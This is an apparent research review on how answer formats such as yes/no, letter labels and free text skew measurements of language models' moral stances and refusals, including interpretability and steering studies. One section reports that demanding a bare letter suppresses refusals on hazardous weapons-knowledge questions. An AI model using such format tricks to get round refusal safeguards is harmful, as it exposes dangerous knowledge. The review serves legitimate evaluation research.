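Huang applied this method to 20 moral dilemmas, on topics such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Each dilemma is a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. The experiment had 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

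Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull. With "yes" printed first, b was −0.91, meaning the model answered "yes" about 5 percent of the time, averaged over the two opposite questions. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the two effects partly cancelled, and b was about −0.5.

These figures use only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of matched replies, because the others each contained at least one reply that the scoring program couldn't classify as yes or no. Most of those replies came from prompts with "no" printed first, so the split between word and position is probably less certain than the total.

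The direction of the order effect varied with the model and the answer labels. In the yes/no questions, Claude models with a sizeable order effect favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite position. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's order effect once and subtract it from later tests.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

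Even after this split, a model's tendency to choose or avoid "yes" could reflect a bias about the word itself or about affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by having the model answer with a letter, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no."

The test has eight versions, which combine two verbs (approve or oppose), two meanings for the letters (A or B for yes) and two printed orders. Each letter means yes in half the versions, and the yes option comes first in half, so a preference for a letter or a position cancels out. The model's stance also cancels out, because answering yes counts in favour of the act in half the versions and against it in the other half. If the model still answers yes more often than no, it prefers answering yes as such, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

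GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed this preference most strongly. In the ordinary yes/no test its b was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the letter test its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning it affirmed the proposal about 71 percent of the time. The result was nearly the same with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

| Configuration | b, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B |
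|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Huang argues that a balanced yes/no test cannot expose verdict attachment, because the affirmative verdict is always tied to the word "yes". That explains why the test can't separate a preference for affirming from a preference for the word, but not why Luna's b was near zero. A model that affirmed most proposals would say "yes" to most questions, making b positive. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancelled Luna's preference for affirming, or that preference appears only when the model has to translate its answer into a label, and the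 experiment doesn't show which.

A further test makes the result look less like a general trait of the model. Huang rewrote the whole question to propose one course of action or the other, instead of swapping one verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the letters and to between +0.07 and +0.13 across three sets of labels, none of them clearly different from zero. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, rewriting the question slightly increased the pull towards "no". The way a researcher reverses the question therefore affects the measured bias.

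Another, more basic objection to balanced pairs is that a person with no opinion can honestly answer "no" both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?". In a study of refusals, two such answers might show abstention rather than bias. Huang can't rule this out for individual answers but gives three reasons to doubt that abstention is the main explanation. First, models nearly always chose a course when they answered in their own words. Second, the pull shrank when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". Third, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet the word had a pull of −0.70 in one and almost none in the other.

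The choice of labels also mattered. When Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had to answer with "I do" or "I do not", the label effect was −0.39, towards "I do not". With 1 and 2 as labels, it was −0.05. In general, the more a label resembled a real yes or no, the more it shifted the answers of models without reasoning towards or away from that label.

### Answering in free text

Huang also removed the answer options. The models read a dilemma and generated free-text replies describing what they would do, and a judge model recorded the chosen course of action, if any. A second judge, from a different model family, labelled the same replies.

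Both judges found a commitment to the same course in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed at all. They never named opposite courses in the 22,471 replies where both found a commitment.

The commitment rate depends on the prompt. One of the twelve prompts begins with "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action, so the rate doesn't show how often a model would take a side without such pressure. Huang also labelled 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts. He agreed with the Claude judge on 87.9 percent of those it had scored and with the GPT judge on 78.3 percent. Nearly all the disagreements were again about whether there was a commitment, which is the distinction a refusal rate depends on. The Claude judge also refused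 to label 294 replies about the vet, all of which the GPT judge labelled.

Huang checked the free-text stances against ratings. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in 24 versions that varied the wording and direction of the scale. The difference between the ratings of the two courses measures stance without using a yes/no answer. Across the dilemmas, the median correlation between this difference and the free-text stance was 0.87. The balanced yes/no stance z correlated equally well with the free-text stance.

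For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, however, free text correlated at 0.84 with the ratings and at only 0.70 with z. This would be expected from a model that nearly always says "no". Its p₊ is close to 0 and its p₋ close to 1 for most dilemmas, so z is near 0 whatever the stance. Balancing the questions removes the bias from the average but can't recover information missing from the answers.

A correlation also shows only that two methods put the dilemmas in a similar order, with similar relative gaps between them. A model could still look more favourable to every act in its free text than in its ratings.

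A second study by the same lead researcher, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), supports the use of free text. It covers 1.1 million replies, collected by October 2026, from eight models in six languages on up to 105 short moral stories. Free sentences and choices between two written-out statements gave similar patterns of judgment, with a median correlation of 0.92. But 81 percent of the free-sentence scores for a story were at either extreme, compared with 49 percent of the scores from the choices. Free sentences are therefore better at showing which side a model takes than how close the decision was.

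### Do models prefer "no"?

Braun tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree, which they might have learned from human text. The experiment used five models and nine tasks based on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In the neutral version, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In the yes/no version, it answered a question such as "Is this clause valid?", where "yes" stood for the first option and "no" for the second.

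In English, the change to yes/no increased the number of answers for the second option by 31 to 203 percent. These are relative increases, and they look different as shares of all answers. The last column of the table is a calculation from Braun's counts for another pair of questions, "Do you agree that …?" and "Do you disagree that …?":

| Model | Second option, neutral version | "No", yes/no version | "Yes", agree and disagree questions combined |
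|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 49% |

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The counts support the claim that yes/no questions produced more negative answers than named options, but not the claim that the models favour the word itself. In the "disagree" version, "no" stands for the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in the neutral version. A consistent model would answer "no" as often as it chose the first option in the neutral version, and all five did so much less often.

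The agree and disagree questions form a balanced pair, so Huang's formula applies to them. It gives b values of +0.20 to +0.30 for four of the models, which is a pull towards "yes", and −0.02 for GPT-4o, which is effectively no pull. The models moved towards the second option regardless of which word stood for it. They may have become more willing to reject a proposed label, or overlooked the "dis" in "disagree". Braun tested only one prompt per version, and only on legal texts, so it is hard to distinguish between these explanations.

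In German and Polish, the yes/no version increased "no" answers for some models and reduced them for others. Huang and colleagues found a more regular pattern with newer models. With plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the bias was towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. It averaged −0.11. They halve the difference between the two questions, so this corresponds to −0.22 on the scale used above, or 39 percent "yes" answers.

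The size of the pull depended mainly on the combination of model and language, but it also differed between experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 had a pull towards "no" in all six languages here, but in Huang's dilemmas its word effect was slightly towards "yes". The two experiments used different stories and asked about different things (mostly right and wrong in one, approval in the other), and either difference could explain the change.

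Huang and colleagues also found that models choosing between written-out statements tended to pick the second statement and to pick the one that repeated a word from the question. If the question asks whether an act was wrong, the statement containing "wrong" has a small advantage. Swapping the order of the statements doesn't remove this advantage, so the researcher also has to ask whether the act was right.

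### Negative questions

English speakers who think that Finn's act was not wrong may answer a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" with either "yes" or "no". Other languages have their own conventions. In Japanese, for example, "hai" ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative statement.

Huang and colleagues had models start their reply with yes or no and then write a full sentence. They read each reply in two ways, by its opening word and by a judge's interpretation of the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions. When other judges checked the conflicts on negative questions, they agreed with the first judge's interpretation 93 to 96 percent of the time.

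The sentences gave nearly the same judgments as free text, with a median correlation of 0.94, so the negative question had changed the meaning of "yes" rather than the models' judgments. First-token scoring would record many of these answers the wrong way round, and a higher first-token probability would not make the record more accurate. For a question like "Shouldn't the assistant delete these files?", it is safer to read the whole reply, and better still to ask a plain question instead.

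### Saying "no" when the model doesn't know

A model's bias towards "no" may also depend on whether it knows the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o on seven sets of factual questions. For each model, they first sorted the questions into those it could answer correctly, those it answered wrongly and those it lacked the knowledge to answer. Then they asked each question as a yes/no question and as a choice between two specific answers.

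The lean towards "no" is the accuracy on questions whose answer is "no" minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes". Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the "no" questions and 60 percent of the "yes" questions correctly, a gap of 30 points. When it chooses between two specific answers instead, the figures are 80 and 76 percent, a gap of 4 points. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two gaps, here 0.13. A positive score means that the yes/no format itself encourages negative answers.

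The bias was strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. Song and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which the model answers "no" because it has no grounds for answering "yes". The bias didn't clearly depend on model size, since it was stronger in GPT-4o than in the much smaller Mistral 7B. Supplying a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

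Offering "unanswerable" as a third option also reduced the bias in most cases, because models usually switched to it more readily from "no" than from "yes". But some of the "no" answers they abandoned had been correct. On yes/no questions that Qwen2.5 7B had shown it could answer, it changed 60 percent of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable", compared with 9 percent of its correct "yes" answers. In a study of refusals, such an option might turn a deliberate "no" into an abstention.

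Printing "(A) Yes (B) No" after the question, so that the model could answer with a letter, usually reduced the bias towards "no" in every model except Mistral. This agrees with Huang's label test, in which words that meant yes or no influenced the answer more than arbitrary symbols did.

### Close decisions

Wording has little effect on a decision that the model would make under almost any wording. Huang describes this with a formula that has three parts: the stance θ from the ratings, a shift m caused by the wording, and a width s that is small when the model switches sharply from one course to the other:

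p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

In an invented example, m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the act 27 percent of the time when "yes" means endorsement and 73 percent when "no" does, so b is −0.46. If it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 95 and 99 percent, and b is only −0.04.

A small average b can therefore have two causes. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still barely favoured either word. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so the wording had few chances to affect its answers.

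If refusals behave the same way, wording would have little effect in a test made up of plainly harmless and plainly dangerous requests, but it would affect borderline ones. Prompts used to detect over-refusal often look dangerous but aren't, so some may well be close decisions for the model.

### Does reasoning help?

In Huang's experiment, reasoning reduced the largest biases. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's b moved from −0.91 to −0.22, which raises its share of "yes" answers from about 5 to 39 percent. The b values of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 also moved towards zero. Song and colleagues, however, found that telling the model to reason step by step increased the negative bias score in most cases.

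Differences between the models are one possible explanation. Song and colleagues tested three small models and GPT-4o, none of them trained to reason at length before answering, while Huang used the built-in reasoning modes of newer models. The questions also differ. A model that reasons about an unfamiliar fact may find no support for it and answer "no", whereas a moral dilemma includes the relevant facts.

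The scores also measure different things, because Huang compares two opposite yes/no questions, while Song and colleagues compare a yes/no question with a choice between specific answers. Song and colleagues' score can therefore also rise because reasoning makes the choices more balanced. They do report that reasoning improved accuracy consistently in the choice format but only slightly or not at all in the yes/no format.

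Part of the disagreement may come from how many decisions are close. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the average pull of the word from −0.40 to about −0.28. But both m and s shrank, and putting Huang's fitted values into the formula gives b of about −0.50 at θ = 0 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. The model seems to have become more decided about most dilemmas but no less biased about those that remained close. Song and colleagues found the most bias on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, which are perhaps the factual equivalent of close decisions. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives a real fall in bias even at θ = 0, although Huang considers the model's fitted value without reasoning reliable only for direction.

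The effect of reasoning also varies by model in Huang's results. GPT-5.4 mini's b rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 with low effort, then fell to +0.11 with high effort. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the order effect, but the pull of the word remained. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that the ordinary b alone would not have shown, since it hardly changed.

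A model may not reason even when a reasoning setting is on. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5 percent of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1 percent. Some comparisons of "reasoning" with "no reasoning" therefore involve almost identical conditions, so studies should report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### From dilemmas to requests

A balanced pair works for a decision with two clear sides. In the refund example, a researcher could ask both "Should the shop approve this refund?" and "Should the shop reject this refund?" A model that favours the word "no" would look strict under the first wording and generous under the second, and z would estimate its stance without this bias.

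A direct request has no such reversed version. If a user writes "Draft this email," the model either drafts it or doesn't, and the request can't be reworded so that "no" would count as drafting it.

The dilemmas also differ from requests because a model that chooses either course has done what the user asked, even if that course is to do nothing. Huang recorded real refusals separately and left them out of the scores. They made up 4.3 percent of the main trials, nearly all on the two dilemmas about the vet, so the experiment provides little evidence about how answer wording changes a refusal rate.

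In those excluded trials, Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the courses of action in the vet dilemmas when reasoning was off or set to low effort. It refused none with a manual reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. Extra reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model used a median of seven reasoning tokens with this budget. Huang found that the provider counted 29 more input tokens when the budget was turned on, and suggests that whatever caused this may also have affected the refusals.

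A measured bias cannot be used to correct individual answers either. Huang used the results for Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas, half of them about AI. The predicted average for the word was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49, but the predictions for single dilemmas had a correlation of only 0.20 with the results. The bias can also change while a model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect fell by about half, while the difference between its answers to the approve and oppose questions stayed at −0.273.

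To measure how answer wording affects refusals, a researcher would have to apply the same crossed design to borderline decisions that models sometimes refuse to make, and count refusals as results instead of excluding them.

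## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far examine how a model's answers vary with its prompts. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also examine the calculations in between. These calculations help explain why a model that refuses to answer an open question will answer the same question when it only has to pick a letter.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. At every token, each layer takes a list of numbers called activations (4,096 in these two models), adjusts it and passes it on. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the next token.

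To find a direction associated with refusal, researchers collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and compare the averages at one layer:

refusal direction = average activations for refused prompts − average activations for answered prompts

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones. The direction is then (4, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely the activations for a new prompt align with this direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Activations of (3, 4) have a similarity of 0.6, and activations of (0, 4) have a similarity of 0.

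Earlier research described refusal as depending on a single direction of this kind. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them changed its refusal rate in nearly the same way. Similarity to one direction is therefore a rough indicator of refusal, and it may miss kinds that were rare in the prompts used to find that direction.

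### Hazardous questions in two forms

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which cover hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the open-ended form, they removed the four options and reworded 830 questions that had referred to them. They sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases.

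In the multiple-choice form, the researchers prompted the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. They recorded a refusal if the most probable next token was not A, B, C or D.

The published counts imply that Llama refused in about 10 percent of its open replies and Qwen in 1.3 percent. When the questions were multiple-choice, the models refused almost none of them, even among those that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open replies. They also answered the refused questions correctly about as often as the rest, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

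Phrase matching can misclassify replies, so the open refusal rates are uncertain. Qwen's results also rest on only 67 refused questions.

### When the letter and the refusal appear

The researchers followed both kinds of answer through the layers with a tuned lens, which uses a small trained converter at each layer to estimate the next-token probabilities from that layer's activations. In multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model had refused the open version of the question.

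To track refusals, they used the first token of each model's usual refusals, which was "I" for Llama and "I" or "As" for Qwen. In open form, the probability of this token rose gradually over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen. It rose further for questions that the model often refused. In multiple-choice form, it stayed near zero.

The token "I" began 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals and only 1.7 percent of its other replies. But refusals were much rarer than answers, so the counts imply that about 87 percent of Llama's replies beginning with "I" were refusals. The corresponding figure for Qwen's two tokens is only about 60 percent. The check is also partly circular, because the phrase list that identified the refusals included "I cannot" and "I can't".

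Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that the model selects a letter so quickly that the slower refusal process never starts. The timing only partly fits this explanation. In Llama, the refusal token starts to become more probable at layer 11 in open form, while the letter doesn't become probable until layer 15. If the two processes were simply racing, we would expect some sign of refusal before layer 15 even in multiple-choice form, but there is none.

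One possible explanation is that the model chooses an option before it chooses a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traced the selection of an answer letter to between one and three middle layers. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B and divided the process into two stages. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations, and then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order.

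Right after the last option, the probes could identify the winning option but not its new letter, which became readable only near where the model answers. The layers in which a letter becomes probable may therefore show when the choice reaches the output rather than when the model makes it.

A second problem is that a high probability for the answer letters leaves little for the refusal token, whatever else is happening in the model. Similarity to the refusal direction doesn't have this limitation. At layer 11 of Llama, this similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for questions that the model mostly refused in open form, and 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03.

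However, a comparison set of harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so even the refused open questions scored closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones. The direction came from a different collection of prompts, which may have weakened the match. In Qwen, all the WMDP values were close to zero, and the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

### The demand for a single letter

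A multiple-choice prompt differs from an open question in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They included the four options in every prompt and varied only the instructions.

| Instructions added to the question and options | Probability of the refusal token |
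|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| A sentence describing the item as multiple-choice | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| The same sentence and a demand for only the letter | about 0.05 |

The instruction to reply with only a letter also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three phrasings of the instruction gave similar results, and moving it between the system prompt and the user's message made no clear difference. Qwen behaved the same way on 40 questions. Most of the drop in the refusal signal therefore came from this instruction, while the printed options alone left much of the signal in place.

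Comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D would produce an answer in all three rows of the table. In the first two rows, a researcher who also reported the probability outside these options would notice a problem. In the third row, this check would reveal little, because the instruction to answer with a bare letter has removed most of that outside probability. Leaving out the instruction keeps the check informative.

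The result agrees with the false-refusal study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. In that study, the instruction "Only answer with the label" reduced refusals overall, but apparently not in two Llama 2 models, so the effect may not hold for every model.

The researchers always paired the demand for a letter with the sentence describing the item, never with an open question, so it is unclear whether "Answer in one word" would suppress refusals when there are no options. They also didn't test "Answer yes or no", which might work like a demand for a letter.

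They also measured only the first token in this comparison, so they would miss a refusal that came after a letter such as "B". Llama had already answered all 154 questions correctly when told to give a letter, and this selection partly explains the high probability of the correct letter.

To test for a causal link, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

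This is evidence that the process producing the letter suppresses refusal, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 in the first row of the table. The researchers report that refusal did not return in Qwen or when the system prompt required a letter. The causal evidence therefore comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of questions, and it may not apply to the strictest prompts.

### A format effect without refusals

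A study of medical advice also found that the format matters most just before the answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models 60 descriptions of symptoms and asked them to recommend one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Both formats used the same descriptions, but the multiple-choice version added the options and instructions at the end.

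Compared with letter answers, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0 to 71.7 percent but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7 to 71.7 percent. Qwen3-8B did 6.7 points worse in free text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also reported better results with letters than with free text, 84.4 versus 78.7 percent, on cases written in patients' language.

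For the smallest model, the gap between multiple-choice and free-text accuracy came mostly from which letter stood for which recommendation. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried every other assignment of the four letters, the model's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 69.8 percent, nearly the same as in free text. A researcher who used only the original assignment might have concluded that multiple-choice tests underestimate small models' knowledge.

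Probes distinguished emergencies from other cases using the activations on the description, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in both formats. The similarity between formats is weak evidence, because these models process text from left to right, so instructions at the end of a prompt can't change the activations on the text before them.

The probes did worse just before the answer, falling to chance for Qwen. They did about equally badly before a free-text answer, so this drop doesn't explain the difference between the formats. The strongest activation patterns at that point differed more clearly. In the Gemma models, the 20 strongest before a letter had almost no overlap with the 20 strongest before a free-text answer. Most of those found only in the multiple-choice version responded mainly to the added options and instructions. When the researchers altered activations associated with the format,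 at most 2 of 60 answers changed, so they don't claim to have found the cause.

Free text also allowed answers that fit none of the letters. In four cases, Gemma 3 12B gave conditional advice, such as going to an emergency department only if blood pressure was above a certain level. A doctor judged three of these replies appropriate. They didn't affect the accuracy gap, because the judge models matched each one to an acceptable letter. However, researchers studying abstention would have to decide whether to count them.

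### Steering towards a refusal

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe a common way to make this vector, which is to average the activations for examples of a behaviour and subtract the average for examples of its opposite. Many of these examples are multiple-choice questions that end in the letter of one option. With a refusal vector made this way, Llama 2 7B Chat picked the refusing option in 90 percent of test questions.

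A high score of this kind could mean that the model has become more likely to refuse, or only more likely to choose an option that describes refusing. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two by applying published vectors for three behaviours to two Llama 2 chat models and measuring the effect on multiple-choice answers and on written replies to open prompts. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score.

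| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in judged score of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |

The margin is the gap in log-probability per token between the option showing the behaviour and the other option. The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the directions of the effects are comparable.

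Steering with the refusal vector strongly shifted both models towards the refusing option. For single-token answers, a rise of 2.80 in the margin multiplies the odds of that option by about 16. But the average judged refusal score for written replies changed by −0.13 points (95 percent interval −0.54 to 0.18), even though the open-ended test used stronger steering.

Sycophancy showed roughly the reverse pattern. The written replies became more sycophantic by 1.11 points on average (interval 0.57 to 1.75), while the multiple-choice margin fell slightly. A researcher with only the multiple-choice results would have reported that the refusal vector worked and the sycophancy vector did not.

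Poor judging is unlikely to explain the refusal result. On 180 replies that people also scored, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.93 overall and 0.88 for refusal. It is harder to rule out that the models already refused most of these prompts, which would have left their scores little room to rise. One judge, GPT-5.1, recorded an average change of exactly zero for refusal, with an interval of zero width, so it probably gave nearly every reply the same score with and without steering.

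### Does the vector follow the meaning or the letter?

Steering can also depend on which label stands for the desired answer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues balanced the labels when they made their vectors, so that A and B (or "Yes" and "No") stood for the target behaviour equally often. The vectors still worked better with one label than with the other, and the better label varied between tests. For several behaviours, steering moved almost half of the items in the wrong direction.

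Gao and colleagues studied this more closely with questions about social norms. They made a vector from prompts in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then applied the same vector to prompts in which the letters had different meanings. Suppose the vector is meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected", and the new prompt uses A for "expected" and B for "taboo". A vector that encodes the meaning would favour A over B, while one that encodes the letters would still favour C over A.

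On average across four models, the vectors mostly shifted answers towards the original letters rather than the intended meanings. The shift towards the original letters was 3.00 to 4.13 under the five new assignments, compared with 4.63 under the original one. The shift towards the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When the researchers made the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the letters almost disappeared.

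Results differed between models and tasks. Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letters once the researchers also varied the symbols and their printed order. On a different set of questions about good and bad actions, the four models on average also followed the meaning more than the letters. A vector made from all six letter assignments reduced the dependence on letters in every model, much as balanced questions reduce a bias towards "yes" or "no".

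However, a preference for a particular letter doesn't seem to explain the refusal result. When the researchers swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94 to 110 percent of their effect on the multiple-choice margin. The refusal vector therefore favoured the option that described a refusal, whichever letter it had, without making the models refuse more in generated text.

### Three readings of one refusal

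In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of measuring the same refusal. They gave Qwen2.5 7B questions it could answer, each with two options, A and B, and instructed it to write "REFUSE" instead of answering. They then trained a probe to find the correct answer in the activations, checked whether the correct letter had a higher probability than the wrong one, and scored the generated text.

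The probe recovered the correct answer every time. The comparison of letters picked it half the time, which is chance level. The model always refused in its generated text. All three results are accurate, but only the text shows the refusal. The comparison of letters would record an A or B for every question, and the probe detects whether the correct answer is represented inside the model, even if the model would not output it.

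The readings also disagreed when the researchers altered the activations. In one test with the 7-billion-parameter model, every reply began with the correct letter, but half also contained a refusal phrase and so counted as both an answer and a refusal. In another test, the model stopped giving the correct answer but did not start refusing. A drop in the probability of an answer therefore does not by itself show that the model is refusing.

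In Qwen2.5 14B, a change to the activations made the letter comparison favour the correct answer every time, but the generated text was still a refusal. Liu and colleagues report the same result for the 32-billion-parameter version, although the comparison is less direct because the successful letter test covered different layers from the original text test. The models were explicitly instructed to withhold an answer, and these refusals may work differently from those learned in safety training.

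### Larger models and reasoning models

The split in the 14-billion-parameter model is a reason to be cautious about applying results from small models to larger ones. Epifantsev and colleagues tested only two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and the steering comparison with written replies used two old Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Gringras found that format changed the scores of much larger models, but in his paired tests he examined only the replies and didn't measure refusals. The letter-only instruction may have a weaker effect on a model that better detects conflicts between instructions and its safety rules, or a stronger effect on one that follows formatting instructions more closely.

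Epifantsev and colleagues turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show what happens when the model can reason about the request before answering.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, they generated five lines of reasoning and sampled five final replies from each line. In all four models, replies to the same request varied considerably less when the reasoning was fixed, and in GPT-OSS-20B they hardly varied at all. If the decision whether to refuse had been settled before the reasoning began, fixing the reasoning would have made little difference.

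Yamaguchi and colleagues examined the reasoning of two models sentence by sentence. In a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually. The researchers drew the 32 requests for each model from those where different lines of reasoning had led to different outcomes, so the results don't show how often reasoning changes a decision in general.

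A measurement taken during the reasoning can also disagree with the final reply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track a refusal score through the reasoning of several models. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the score was high for much of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the final answer. In better-aligned models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, the score dropped little or not at all. A researcher who read the score halfway through would overestimate how often the models that did poorly on safety tests refuse.

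Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models, but they can test how the letter-only instruction affects refusals. They could give a model the same questions with and without options, and with and without a demand for a one-word or one-letter answer, then sample full replies and count the refusals in each version. This would include the combination that Epifantsev and colleagues left out, an open question with a demand for a very short answer. The test would also work for reasoning models.

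## How well judge models label refusals and rubric criteria

A study that counts refusals in thousands of full replies needs an automatic way to label each reply. Researchers can check the automatic labels against people's labels. Checking them against another automatic method takes less work, but the two methods may make the same mistakes.

### Phrase lists and trained classifiers

A list of refusal phrases fits the model whose refusals it was drawn from. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) lists the most frequent tokens in refusals of harmful prompts from two model families. The list for Qwen2.5 has 17 tokens, including "sorry", "illegal" and "ethical". The list for Llama 3.1 has ten and includes none of those three. Only five tokens are on both lists, and one of them is "can", which is also common in helpful replies.

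Li and Kasneci look only at the first four tokens of a reply, where they consider the overlap with helpful answers negligible. They need token probabilities because their method adjusts a model's activations step by step, which requires a score that changes smoothly. They use a judge model instead to report how often a model refuses harmless prompts.

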